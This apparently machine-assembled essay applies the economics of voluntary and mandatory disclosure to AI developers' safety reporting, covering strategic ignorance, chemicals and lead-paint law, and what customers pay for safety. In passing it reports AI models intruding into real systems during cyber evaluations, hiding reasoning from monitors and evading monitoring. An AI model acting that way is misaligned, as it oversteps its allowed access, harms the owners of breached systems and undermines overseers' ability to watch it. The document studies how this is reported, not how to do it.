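Incidents discovered by outsiders can provide a rough estimate of how many a developer has not disclosed. Suppose researchers independently found ten incidents involving one developer's models, and the developer had already disclosed four of them. If those ten were typical, it had disclosed about 40% of its incidents. If it had disclosed 20 in total, there would be about 50, including 30 that it had not noticed or was withholding.

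The true number would probably be higher, because the incidents that outsiders find easily are also the ones a developer is most likely to notice and report. This method needs observations like Transluce's discovery, but one failed attack with an uncertain link to OpenAI is far too little for an estimate.

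## Checking whether the developer avoids finding out

A developer that never runs a test has no result to hide. Strategic ignorance means avoiding a test because the firm would have to disclose the result or act on it. The models of Dye and of Jung and Kwon assume that chance determines whether a firm has evidence. If the firm decides for itself whether to test, a law that requires it to disclose its results may lead it to run fewer tests.

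### A disclosure duty that stops all testing

Suppose 100 firms each sell one product. Each product is equally likely to do its buyer $0 or $10 of harm, and at first nobody knows which. A buyer pays $20 minus the harm he expects. Any firm can test its product, at a cost that ranges evenly across the firms from $0 to $6.67.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that finds no harm proves it and sells its product for $20, while a firm that finds harm stays silent. Buyers can't tell the silent firm from one that never tested. Suppose 50 of 100 firms test. Then 25 prove that their products are safe, 25 hide a harm of $10, and the 50 that didn't test have an average harm of $5. The average harm among the 75 silent firms is $6.67, so their products sell for $13.33. A test gives a firm an even chance of raising its price by $6.67 and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth $3.33. Half the firms can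 test for less than that, which is the share we assumed.

In general, if a share T of the firms test, silence implies a harm of

H = [5(1 − T) + 10(T/2)] / [(1 − T) + T/2] = 5 / (1 − T/2)

and a test is worth H/2.

Now suppose a law makes firms disclose whatever they learn. A firm that tests will sell its product for either $20 or $10, which averages $15. Buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect a harm of $5 and also pay $15. Testing doesn't raise a firm's expected price, so no firm pays for a test and the public learns nothing. The law fails to expose the 25 hidden hazards it was meant to reveal, and it eliminates the 25 proofs of safety.

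The $3.33 price gap disappears for two reasons. Firms that test can no longer hide bad results, which lowers their average price from $16.67 to $15. Buyers also stop suspecting that firms without results are hiding bad ones, so the price for firms that do not test rises from $13.33 to $15.

The ignorance does no damage in this example, because the product is worth more than the worst harm it can do and people would buy it anyway. The duty also saves the firms about $83 in testing costs. Information has social value only if somebody can use it, for instance to refuse the product, take precautions or repair the fault.

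### Free tests, costly tests and hunches

The argument began with Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), which studied sellers who can test their products for free. It found that a seller may skip testing, and so have nothing to disclose, only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding its results, because testing is free, so sellers test and reveal everything. Under a disclosure duty, buyers can believe that a silent seller has not tested, because a seller with results would have to disclose them.

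*Voluntary disclosure* (Farrell 1985) assumes that tests are costly. Some firms therefore don't test, and firms that find bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them, as in the example. Farrell recognized that firms might learn less if they had to disclose, but he did not work out whether mandatory or voluntary disclosure was better for society.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, compares voluntary disclosure with a duty to disclose and favours the duty for sellers. He distinguishes information that raises a thing's value from foreknowledge, which only changes who profits from the sale. Freedom to stay silent gives sellers too strong a reason to investigate, as with the $83 the firms spent on unnecessary tests. In an early version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain that the duty is always better in Shavell's model because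 sellers capture everything buyers would be willing to pay, so they have the right incentive to test even when they must disclose the results.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* objects that owners often know more than buyers even before investigating, and finds that in that case a disclosure duty no longer produces the best possible outcome.

A hunch also makes it harder to stay ignorant without arousing suspicion. Suppose each firm privately knows the odds that its product is harmful, these odds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a test costs $1. Even under a disclosure duty, firms with low odds of harm will test because they expect to prove their products safe. Buyers then think worse of the rest, which pushes more firms to test, until only the worst fifth remain untested. Their odds of harm average 90%, so their products sell for $11. A firm with 80% odds would also get $11 on average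 by testing, since it would expect a price of $12 and pay $1 for the test. Without hunches, no firm would test.

An AI developer usually has some idea of how a test will turn out, because it has tested earlier models and watched the new one during training. If it skips a test that it ran on the previous model, a reader can reasonably suspect that it feared a bad result.

### When a duty helps and when it backfires

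Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) sets out the argument most fully. In their model, each firm sells a different product. A firm does not know how much harm its product will do, but it knows how much testing would cost. Consumers value the product differently, so a firm that raises its price loses some customers. Consumers cannot see whether a firm has tested its product. Social welfare is the value consumers get from the products, minus the harm, production costs and testing costs.

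Their first three propositions concern firms that do not have to pay for the harm. In the first, a firm that tests must disclose the result, and consumers expect average harm from a firm that discloses nothing. Unlike in the example above, testing still has value to the firm, because it can adjust its price to the result.

Suppose a firm would sell 20 units if price and expected harm were both zero, and one fewer for each dollar added to either. With no production costs, it earns $100 if buyers know the harm is $0, $25 if they know it is $10, and $56.25 if they expect $5. If harms of $0 and $10 are equally likely, the firm earns an average of $62.50 when buyers learn the test result, so the test is worth $6.25 to the firm even if it must disclose the result. The test is worth twice that to society, because consumers gain too. If disclosure were voluntary, the test would be worth at least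 $21.88 to the firm.

In the second proposition, a firm under voluntary disclosure reveals its result only if the harm is smaller than consumers would infer from its silence. Consumers infer more than average harm from silence, so they are too suspicious of firms that have not tested and too trusting of firms that are hiding bad results. In the third, either voluntary disclosure or a duty to disclose can be better for society. A duty gives consumers better information about what firms have learned, but firms learn more if they can keep bad results to themselves, and some of what they learn is good news that they publish.

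Polinsky and Shavell show this with two numerical examples. Ninety percent of consumers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The product causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half.

| | Harm is 4 in 80% of products | Harm is 4 in 25% of products |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, under a duty | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Value of a test to the firm, if disclosure is voluntary | 0.53 | 0.218 |
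| Firms that test, under a duty | Half | None |
| Firms that test, if disclosure is voluntary | Half | Half |
| Welfare under a duty | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare if disclosure is voluntary | 0.70 | 0.163 |

In the first case the same firms test under both rules, so the duty only improves what consumers know. Without it, people who value the product at 5 keep buying versions that cause harm of 6. In the second case the duty lowers the value of a test to just below 0.2, so no firm tests. Most consumers then buy nothing, because they never learn which products are safe enough for them.

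Voluntary disclosure has a small advantage in the second case, which depends on the price of the test. If the cheaper test cost 0.1, half the firms would run it under either rule and welfare would be the same. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

The last two propositions add liability. If firms pay for harm only when they were careless, they take enough care to avoid paying, and the earlier results still hold. If firms always pay, consumers expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

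### Who can tell what a firm knows, and who bears the harm

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm holds information. Otherwise a firm could test, hide a bad result and claim it had never tested, and the duty to disclose would have no effect. They also assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has not tested. They admit that the two assumptions are in some tension, but respond that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

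If an auditor could certify that a firm had not tested, the effect would be the same as a duty to disclose. In the example with 100 firms, the untested firms would get a certificate and sell for $15. Buyers would know that the other silent firms were hiding a harm of $10, so a test would again be worth nothing. A reviewer with access to a developer's records therefore makes it harder for the developer to hide a bad result by claiming not to have tested, but may also give it less reason to test.

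The other assumption is that buyers bear the harm. If the harm falls on strangers and buyers pay $20 whatever the test shows, testing is worth nothing to the firm under either rule, so a duty to tell buyers the result cannot discourage testing. But a firm may still avoid testing if a bad result would lead a regulator to step in or help someone sue.

### Chemicals, drugs and lead paint

American chemicals law created that kind of incentive. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces how the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 came to discourage testing, although its supporters had expected it to increase testing. A company planning to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days ahead and hand over any health data it had or could reasonably obtain, but it did not have to run any tests. If there were signs of an unreasonable risk, the agency could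 extend its review, demand more information or restrict the chemical.

The Ames test, which uses bacteria to find chemicals that damage DNA and might therefore cause cancer, was cheap, at $1,000 to $2,000. The industry routinely used it on potential products before the law passed. Commercial laboratories expanded because they expected more work, but it never came. In 1983 a congressional researcher told senators that only 17% of the notices contained results on DNA damage, although more than 90% contained required details such as the chemical's identity and likely uses. He did not think cost was the reason. In 1977 a legal scholar had pointed to a different reason, which was that a positive result in a simple test could lead the agency to demand a much more expensive one.

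The 17% figure counts only what companies submitted, and some may have tested without reporting it. A representative of Union Carbide told the same hearing that companies were testing more. Creager acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a study was never done or just never shared. But a company whose tests found no problem had good reason to report them, so if testing had been widespread, more results should have appeared in the notices. The larger weakness is that the history does not compare these companies with similar ones outside the law, so it cannot show how much testing the law prevented.

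The pattern lasted until at least 2005, when GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies generally did not test new chemicals unless a rule required it. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* cites an older finding that 78% of the chemicals in highest-volume use had not had even minimal toxicity testing. That figure is weaker evidence of avoidance because it covers established chemicals that nobody had required companies to test.

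Drug companies behave differently before approval, when they have to prove that a product is safe. Creager reports that they routinely test for genetic damage and usually drop substances that fail. One study she cites found that 7% of marketed drugs tested positive for causing mutations, compared with 20% of commercial chemicals.

After approval, a drug company can sell a drug without any more good results, and a bad result can only hurt sales. Polinsky and Shavell, in an early version of their paper, cite an estimate that the 20 largest drug manufacturers spent $800 million on monitoring the safety of approved drugs in 2003. Research and development across the industry cost $51.3 billion in 2005, and most of that went on testing products. Strategic ignorance could explain this difference, but monitoring is also much cheaper than running trials, so the figures do not show that companies avoided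 learning about side effects.

The American rule on lead paint in housing comes closest to the duty in the economists' models. Since December 1996, anyone selling or renting out a home built before 1978 has had to disclose any lead paint hazard they know of. According to EPA guidance, they do not have to test for lead, but they can be sued for triple damages if they fail to give the proper information. An owner who suspects lead therefore has a good reason not to test.

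Buyers can check for themselves, however, and the rule gives them ten days to arrange an inspection. Zhao (2017), in *Environmental Regulation, Pollution, and Public Health*, reports the main finding of Bae's *Reducing Environmental Risks by Information Disclosure* (2012), that buyers became more likely to test for lead after the rule took effect. Zhao also compared homes built before and after 1978, and found signs that landlords had reduced the hazards, as well as lower levels of lead in the blood of tenants' children. These findings don't show whether sellers tested less, but they do suggest that a known-hazard rule can work despite the incentive to avoid testing, provided that the other side learns what to look for and can inspect the product.

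### Why an AI developer might look anyway

An AI developer's safety framework can discourage testing much as the chemicals law did. A result above a threshold may oblige the developer to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. The law may also require it to report what it finds, and a written result can become evidence in a lawsuit. These consequences tend to be greater for more serious findings, so they most strongly discourage the tests likely to find something serious.

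Developers also need test results to build a product that works, and this need can outweigh a disclosure duty's discouraging effect on testing. In the example of the 100 firms, suppose a firm that finds a fault can repair it for $4 and prove that it has done so. Under a duty, a firm that tests now ends up with $20 if it finds no fault or $16 if it repairs one. The average is $18, compared with $15 for a firm that does not test. The test is worth $3, so 45 firms run it. Voluntary disclosure would give the same result, because a firm with a faulty product does better by repairing it than by staying silent.

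If the repair costs $8, a test is worth only $1 under the duty, and 15 firms run one. With voluntary disclosure, 50 firms would test, but the 25 that found a fault would sell the product unrepaired for $13.33, because repairing it would leave them with $12. The duty cuts testing by more than two thirds, but it is the only rule under which any firm makes a repair.

Some faults in AI models are cheap to fix, like the $4 repair. When OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were easier to jailbreak, it could adjust what they refused. A tendency to hide reasoning from monitors may be far more expensive to remove, and a developer that found it might have to shelve the model.

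Staff make it harder for a developer to avoid finding out what its model can do. Researchers often want to know, and a manager who forbids an obvious test gives them something to leak. Employees will talk about models that nobody outside has seen, as the insiders who spoke to Axios did.

Outsiders will run some tests once a model is on sale, as home buyers did with lead paint. A developer that skipped a test AISI or METR would run anyway would gain little time and might look incompetent. Capability tests also help sell the product.

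A developer is therefore most plausibly avoiding finding out where these pressures are weak: when it uses its own models, when faults are expensive to repair, and when the people harmed are not customers. A developer may also choose a test that reveals little. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate. For example, a developer might test only whether a model falls below a threshold, which would satisfy a framework without revealing how close the model came to it.

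### Other reasons for a missing result

A missing result can mean that the developer ran out of time. Haste might explain the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late one for Deep Research. But a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, because the developer may have had the results and not finished writing them up. In that case, it was slow to disclose what it knew.

Sometimes a developer lacks information because nobody has a good method for getting it. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and METR had few tasks long enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In both cases the evaluators tried to find out and reported the limits of their tests, which makes it unlikely that they wanted to stay ignorant.

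A developer can also decide that a new analysis is unnecessary, as Anthropic did when it wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8. This saves effort if the decision is right, but the developer makes it itself, before doing the analysis that might show it was wrong.

Anthropic's failure to read its records is closer to avoidable ignorance. The company already had the record of the January intrusion by a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, could have read it safely, and could have run an automatic scan to pick out suspicious transcripts.

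Nothing public shows that Anthropic left those records unread on purpose. Inattention is more likely, because a company that wanted to stay ignorant would probably not have widened its search after finding the intrusion. The effect on the people whose systems the model entered was the same either way. A duty to disclose known incidents would not have applied to this one until Anthropic found it, but a duty worded like the one in the chemicals law, which covered data a company could reasonably obtain, might have applied earlier.

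### Anthropic's halt in external cyber evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taken alone, this looks like a company avoiding bad news, because outside evaluators are the hardest for a developer to control and the industry was already being criticized on this subject.

But the tests had become a plausible source of harm. That month Anthropic found the three intrusions that its models had made during cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluator who asks a model to attack a practice network must be sure it cannot reach a real one. Continuing the tests before anyone had checked the barriers would have put strangers at risk. If a laboratory stopped work on a virus after a leak, people would not normally accuse it of fearing the results.

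Anthropic's other conduct also favours the safety explanation. While new evaluations were on hold, it searched past ones for intrusions and published what it found. It also disclosed the halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so readers knew some evidence would be missing. A company that wanted to benefit from not knowing would have done better to stop the evaluations without announcing it.

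If a developer halts a dangerous test for safety reasons, those reasons no longer apply once evaluators have a secure network. A developer that still refused to run the test would be avoiding the result or protecting something else. It would also matter whether the developer released more capable models in the meantime and described them as if they had passed. A halted test gives customers no evidence that a model is safe, whatever the developer's motive.

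### Assuming the worst without a result

In August 2026, before it released Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company practising strategic ignorance would have waited for proof and meanwhile treated the model as less dangerous. A developer that assumes the higher level until tests show otherwise has to apply the safeguards even without proof, so it gains nothing by avoiding the tests.

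In the example with 100 firms, suppose the disclosure duty is in force, but everyone treats an untested product as if it did the full $10 of harm. A firm gets $10 if it does not test and $15 on average if it does. A test is now worth $5, so 75 firms run it, compared with none when buyers assumed average harm and 50 when disclosure was voluntary.

OpenAI's practice is evidence against a general habit of avoiding bad news, though weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. A warning about cyber capability also advertises the model, so it hurts the developer less than admitting that a model deceives its users. The developer also decides when its doubts are serious enough to assume that a model has reached a given capability level. It can make that assumption instead of measuring the capability, in which case outsiders learn of the precaution but get no figure. That did not happen with the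 later models, since OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold.

The incentive applies to each risk separately. A developer that assumed the worst about cyberattacks, but waited for proof that a model was hiding its reasoning, would still have a reason not to look for hidden reasoning.

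## Checking whether customers pay for safety that protects others

In the example of the five developers, the safest model sold for $50 because buyers expected to be better off with it. Suppose instead that the grade measures how hard it is for a criminal to use the model against strangers. A buyer who thinks only of her own interests will pay $30 for any of the five models. Proof of the grades would therefore neither help the grade 5 developer nor hurt the grade 1 developer. Safe developers have no more reason to disclose their grades than dangerous ones, so outsiders can't infer anything about a developer's safety from its silence.

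Buyers who expect full compensation for harm also ignore risk, but in Polinsky and Shavell's model the firm raises its price to cover that compensation, which steers customers away from the most dangerous products. When strangers bear the harm and nobody compensates them, neither the price nor sales reflect it.

### How the threshold rises when customers care less

Most customers probably care about strangers a little. Take the developers with grades spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a disclosure cost c of $10. Customers used to pay $1 per point of grade, but now they pay only a share s of that, because much of the safety benefits other people. A developer at the threshold t gets st if it proves its grade and st/2 if it stays silent, so

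st − c = st/2, which gives t = 2c/s

| Share of safety that customers value (s) | Developers that stay silent | Average grade of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lowest 20% | 10 |
| 0.5 | lowest 40% | 20 |
| 0.25 | lowest 80% | 40 |
| 0.2 | all | 50 |

In the last row, proving a perfect grade raises the price from $10 to $20, which only just covers the cost. Silent developers are then, on average, as safe as the whole industry, so a reader who treated silence as a sign of danger would be wrong about many safe models.

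Weak concern for strangers does not prevent disclosure by itself. If proof were free, any value of s above zero would bring the threshold down to zero. Suppose a perfect grade would be worth $10 billion more to a developer than the worst grade if customers valued safety fully, but customers value only 1% of it. A developer can then gain at most $100 million. If a system card costs $3 million, only the worst 6% of developers stay silent. If the card also gives away secrets worth $47 million, the total cost is $50 million and all developers stay silent. So developers may publish routine results about risks to strangers but withhold details that rivals could use.

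Some customers might pay less for a safer model, because a safeguard that stops criminals will sometimes block an honest request too. If customers dislike these refusals more than they value the protection of strangers, s is negative, and the developers with the loosest safeguards gain by proving how loose they are.

Even customers who care about harm to others may not act on that concern. A customer may find out if a model leaks her files, but she will probably never learn if it helped someone attack a hospital. Manili's *Externalities and the Regulatory Role of Information Disclosure in Markets* (2022) adds this lack of feedback to Grossman's model. Buyers who never expect to learn the truth tend to believe the most agreeable thing the seller's statements allow, so makers of harmful products can stay vague and lose few sales. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) explains that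 cleaner firms then cannot charge as much, because customers see less difference between the products.

Daughety and Reinganum (2006) found in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* that even a few customers who always buy as if the product were very safe can weaken the incentive to disclose. Their model concerns harm to the buyer, who has more reason to be careful than someone buying a product that endangers only strangers.

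### Which risks fall on the customer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, because the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victims. AI risks differ greatly in how much of the harm reaches the customer.

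| Risk | Who bears most of the harm | What a customer gains by choosing a safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, data leaks, agents that damage the customer's own systems | The customer | Most of the benefit |
| Break-ins at other firms | Other firms | A little, if people would blame the customer |
| Mass-casualty misuse, loss of human control over a model | The public | Almost nothing |

Customers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But one customer's choice of model hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so she gains very little by paying for a safer model.

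If sales were the only reason to disclose, developers would publish good results on errors and data leaks, but say less about harm to other firms and almost nothing about catastrophes. Recent system cards do not fit this prediction. The cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all discuss subjects such as sabotage, catastrophic risk or monitorability, which matter mainly to the public.

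Coverage of a subject shows only that the developer was willing to discuss it. Still, customers' willingness to pay is unlikely to explain why developers publish so much about risks to the public, particularly admissions such as OpenAI's that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better at evading monitoring. Safety frameworks and legal duties probably explain some of this reporting, and other audiences may explain more of it.

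The prediction is more accurate for unreleased models, which have no customers. The public learned about some of the most worrying of these models from anonymous insiders, although OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the failures of its long-running model.

### What people pay to protect others

Experiments with other products show that some buyers will pay to avoid harming strangers. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed third parties and a more expensive way reduced the harm. In their Swiss study, many buyers and sellers consistently preferred to avoid the harm, and the responsible products sold at a higher price. But people may behave better in a laboratory than in a shop because they know researchers are studying them.

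Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, ran experiments in 26 American grocery stores. They put either a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for poor farmers, or an uninformative placebo label on the two best-selling bulk coffees that qualified for it. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label. In a second test, they raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held fairly steady after an 8% increase, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%, so revenue from it fell by about 24%.

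Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, a premium of about 16%. The survey overstated what buyers would actually pay, at least for the cheaper coffee.

These results may still overstate what people would pay for safer AI. Fair Trade farmers received a premium of about 20 cents on each pound of coffee, so every purchase helped them, whatever other shoppers bought. But a customer who chooses an AI model with strong safeguards may protect nobody from misuse, because a criminal can use a rival model with weaker safeguards.

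Studies of AI customers have mostly covered harm to the customers themselves. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Each user made six choices between hypothetical plans that varied in price and three other features. On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations from being used in training. The plans did not vary in how much danger the model posed to people other than the user.

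Human review is also one way to catch people who misuse a model, so the survey suggests that some customers would pay to remove a safeguard that protects strangers. However, the survey did not describe review as a safeguard for others, and people might have answered differently if it had. Zou also cautions that the figures come from hypothetical choices, not purchases.

Other research suggests that people will pay to protect their own data. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found in an experiment that users were willing to overpay for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Usercentrics' *Over Half of Consumers Will Pay More for Brands That Are Transparent* (2026) reports that 52% of 11,000 consumers said they would pay more, 7% on average, for brands that were open about how they used AI with customers' data. Usercentrics sells privacy technology, so it has an interest in that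 result.

Evidence is mixed even on whether customers will pay to protect their own privacy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee, but privacy concern made no significant difference. If customers' concern about their own data has such an uncertain effect on whether they pay, their concern for strangers may have even less effect.

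### Why voters and customers give different answers

As citizens, Americans want far more safety than these studies suggest they would pay for as customers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing development would be good.

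The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Suppose 100 million people use AI, and a safeguard that costs $1 per user would remove a danger that each of them would pay $3 to remove. They would all vote for a rule requiring it. But if the safeguard is optional and each purchase removes one 100-millionth of the danger, a customer who pays $1 provides $3 of protection spread across all users, and her own share is far less than a cent. She will buy the cheaper model unless she values other people's safety at least a third as much as her own.

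A poll about rules therefore does not measure s. A better study would offer people two models that are equally useful to them, describe the danger each poses to others, and vary the price.

### What business buyers demand

A business has more to lose than a household if its AI model harms outsiders, because they may sue it or stop buying from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells to competing firms, which use its model in their own products. The developer can gain from making the model safer even if an accident would not damage its own reputation. How much it gains depends on how the firms compete and what fees they negotiate for access. This gives a developer a reason to prevent accidents that people would blame on its customers, such as a hospital's AI model giving a patient dangerous advice. The same reason does not apply to a criminal using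 the model elsewhere, because the hospital would not be blamed.

Businesses can also protect themselves without learning how safe a model is. Tomei and colleagues note that, to keep up sales, AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. A business with that promise is in much the same position as the fully compensated buyers in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The indemnity reduces its need to read a system card and gives it no reason to ask about harm that nobody could trace to the business.

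Companies rarely publish their purchasing terms, so outsiders know little about what most of them require. Two public examples concern governments, and in both the buyer wanted fewer limits on how it could use the product. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. That label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar firms that worked with the government from working with Anthropic. The company publicly refused the demand.

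The other example is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), its terms prevent the companies from denying service to particular government bodies or halting it because of a boycott. Evidence that a supplier would restrict dangerous uses could make buyers like these less likely to choose that supplier. But we can't infer from two politically charged contracts what an ordinary bank or manufacturer asks for.

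### Why Anthropic's growth does not settle the matter

Anthropic presents itself as a developer that puts safety first, and it has grown quickly. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store when OpenAI accepted a deal with the Pentagon, and *Pathways to AGI* takes this as a sign that the market may reward Anthropic's mission. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 288 million in February 2026 to 722 million in March.

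Some of these people probably switched for ethical reasons. But the dispute also gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity, and website visits don't show that people paid. The new users were also responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude without restrictions, rather than to a good result in a safety report.

Business customers and developers who build on Anthropic's models supplied about 80% of its revenue, and the consumer service supplied the other 20%. By February, its programming tool, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, though only 7% of users made it their main assistant overall. A company could grow like this simply because programmers liked its product.

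Among users who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, so many people rely on a product they may not trust most. Zou also cannot tell whether using Claude makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to choose it. In the survey, trust largely means confidence that a company will handle users' sensitive information responsibly, so the results are little evidence of whether users value safety that protects strangers.

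Safety and usefulness are hard to separate in sales figures, because a model that follows instructions and admits its mistakes is both safer and more useful. The coffee experiment could isolate the value of the label because the coffee stayed the same. A comparable test for AI would keep the model and its price the same and measure how sales changed after the developer published new evidence about harm to outsiders.

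### What other audiences would lose in a catastrophe

Rewards from investors, insurers and staff affect the threshold in the same way as customers' payments. If each proven point of safety earns a developer s dollars from customers and a dollars from everyone else, the threshold becomes

t = 2c/(s + a)

With c = 10 and s = 0.2, no developer discloses if only customers pay for safety. If other audiences paid another 30 cents per point, the disclosure threshold would fall from 100 to 40.

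Investors can lose no more than they put in. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Bloomberg reported for OpenAI, its shareholders would bear at most an eighth of a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain it is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If the expected return is 100, the uncertainty is 40 and λ is 0.5, the investment is worth 80. Safety reports that halved the uncertainty would raise its value to 90. During a boom, when investors worry less, λ might be 0.1, and the same reports would raise the value only from 96 to 98. Harm to strangers does not enter the formula unless somebody makes the company pay for it.

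A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy has more reason to care. Suppose it has 1% of its money in an AI developer, and a catastrophe makes those shares worthless and cuts the value of its other investments by 20%. The fund loses 20.8% of its money, and about 95% of that loss comes from the other investments. It would gain from disclosure that helped prevent the catastrophe, even if the disclosure lowered the developer's share price. But such a fund may have little influence over the developer compared with the founders and early investors, whose wealth depends much more on the company's success.

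Insurers can reward safety through lower premiums. Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property owners responded to rising premiums by making improvements such as new roofs. An AI developer might similarly show an insurer its test results in return for cheaper cover, although the public would not necessarily see them. But the insurer has a direct financial stake only in the losses its policy covers, up to the policy limit. If it sold a developer $500 million of cover, it would pay at most 0.5% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, and nothing if the policy excluded that kind of harm.

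An insurer with many business customers could face larger losses, because a fault in one widely used model might cause claims across several industries at once. That gives it a reason to demand evidence from the developer, but it could also exclude AI from its policies or pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, on which they lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

Staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and they may also feel responsible for it. Unlike scattered customers, they can act together. In 2018, after reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it later published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

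The Maven protest shows that staff can penalize a company for harm to outsiders, and why a company might keep such work quiet. Protests have not ended the Project Nimbus contract. Staff who own shares also stand to lose money if a frank report delays a product. Some leave anyway, like the Anthropic researcher who quit publicly in September 2026 over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

Regulators act for the people who would be harmed, but they do not share a developer's profits and would not personally bear the losses from a disaster. They could reward good evidence with quicker approvals or fewer inspections. At present they have more reason to react to bad news than to good, since the public is more likely to blame an official for missing a danger than for delaying a safe product. A developer that expects this will see the regulator's attention as a reason not to disclose, unless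 the regulator treats a missing report at least as severely as a bad one.

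## Checking whether readers draw the right conclusion from silence

Even when proof is free and everyone knows that a developer has it, unraveling still depends on buyers working out what silence means.

### A laboratory test of silence

Jin and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion from silence, using a game in which the other conditions for unraveling held. The 324 players, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number.

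Receivers earned more the closer their guesses were to the true number, while senders earned more the higher the receivers guessed. A sender gained 110 units if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. According to the theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers who hear nothing should guess 1.

Some players got no feedback between rounds. Others found out after each round what the number was, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and how much they themselves had earned.

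| Secret number | Senders who reported it, no feedback | Average guess after a report, no feedback | Senders who reported it, with feedback | Average guess after a report, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.4 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 42% | 2.2 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.0 | 85% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 94% | 4.0 | 96% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 95% | 4.8 | 95% | 5.0 |

Without feedback, the numbers that senders withheld averaged 1.8, but receivers' guesses averaged 2.3. Receivers knew that silence suggested a low number but underestimated how low. A sender with a 1 therefore did much better by staying silent, since reporting it led to an average guess of only 1.4. A sender with a 2 did about equally well either way, and reporting was clearly better only for numbers of 3 or more. Most senders seem to have understood this. Senders' estimates of what receivers would guess after silence were close to the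 truth, and over 85% of their decisions were consistent with those estimates.

Receivers made mistakes because they misjudged senders. Those without feedback thought that only about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had, so they overestimated how many silent senders had a 2. Playing as a sender did not correct this. Many players switched roles between rounds, and those who withheld low numbers skilfully were still too trusting when someone withheld a number from them. Raising the stakes tenfold did not help receivers either.

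The average guess also obscures differences between receivers. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most were near one of two extremes, either drawing roughly the right conclusion from silence or treating it as if it carried no information.

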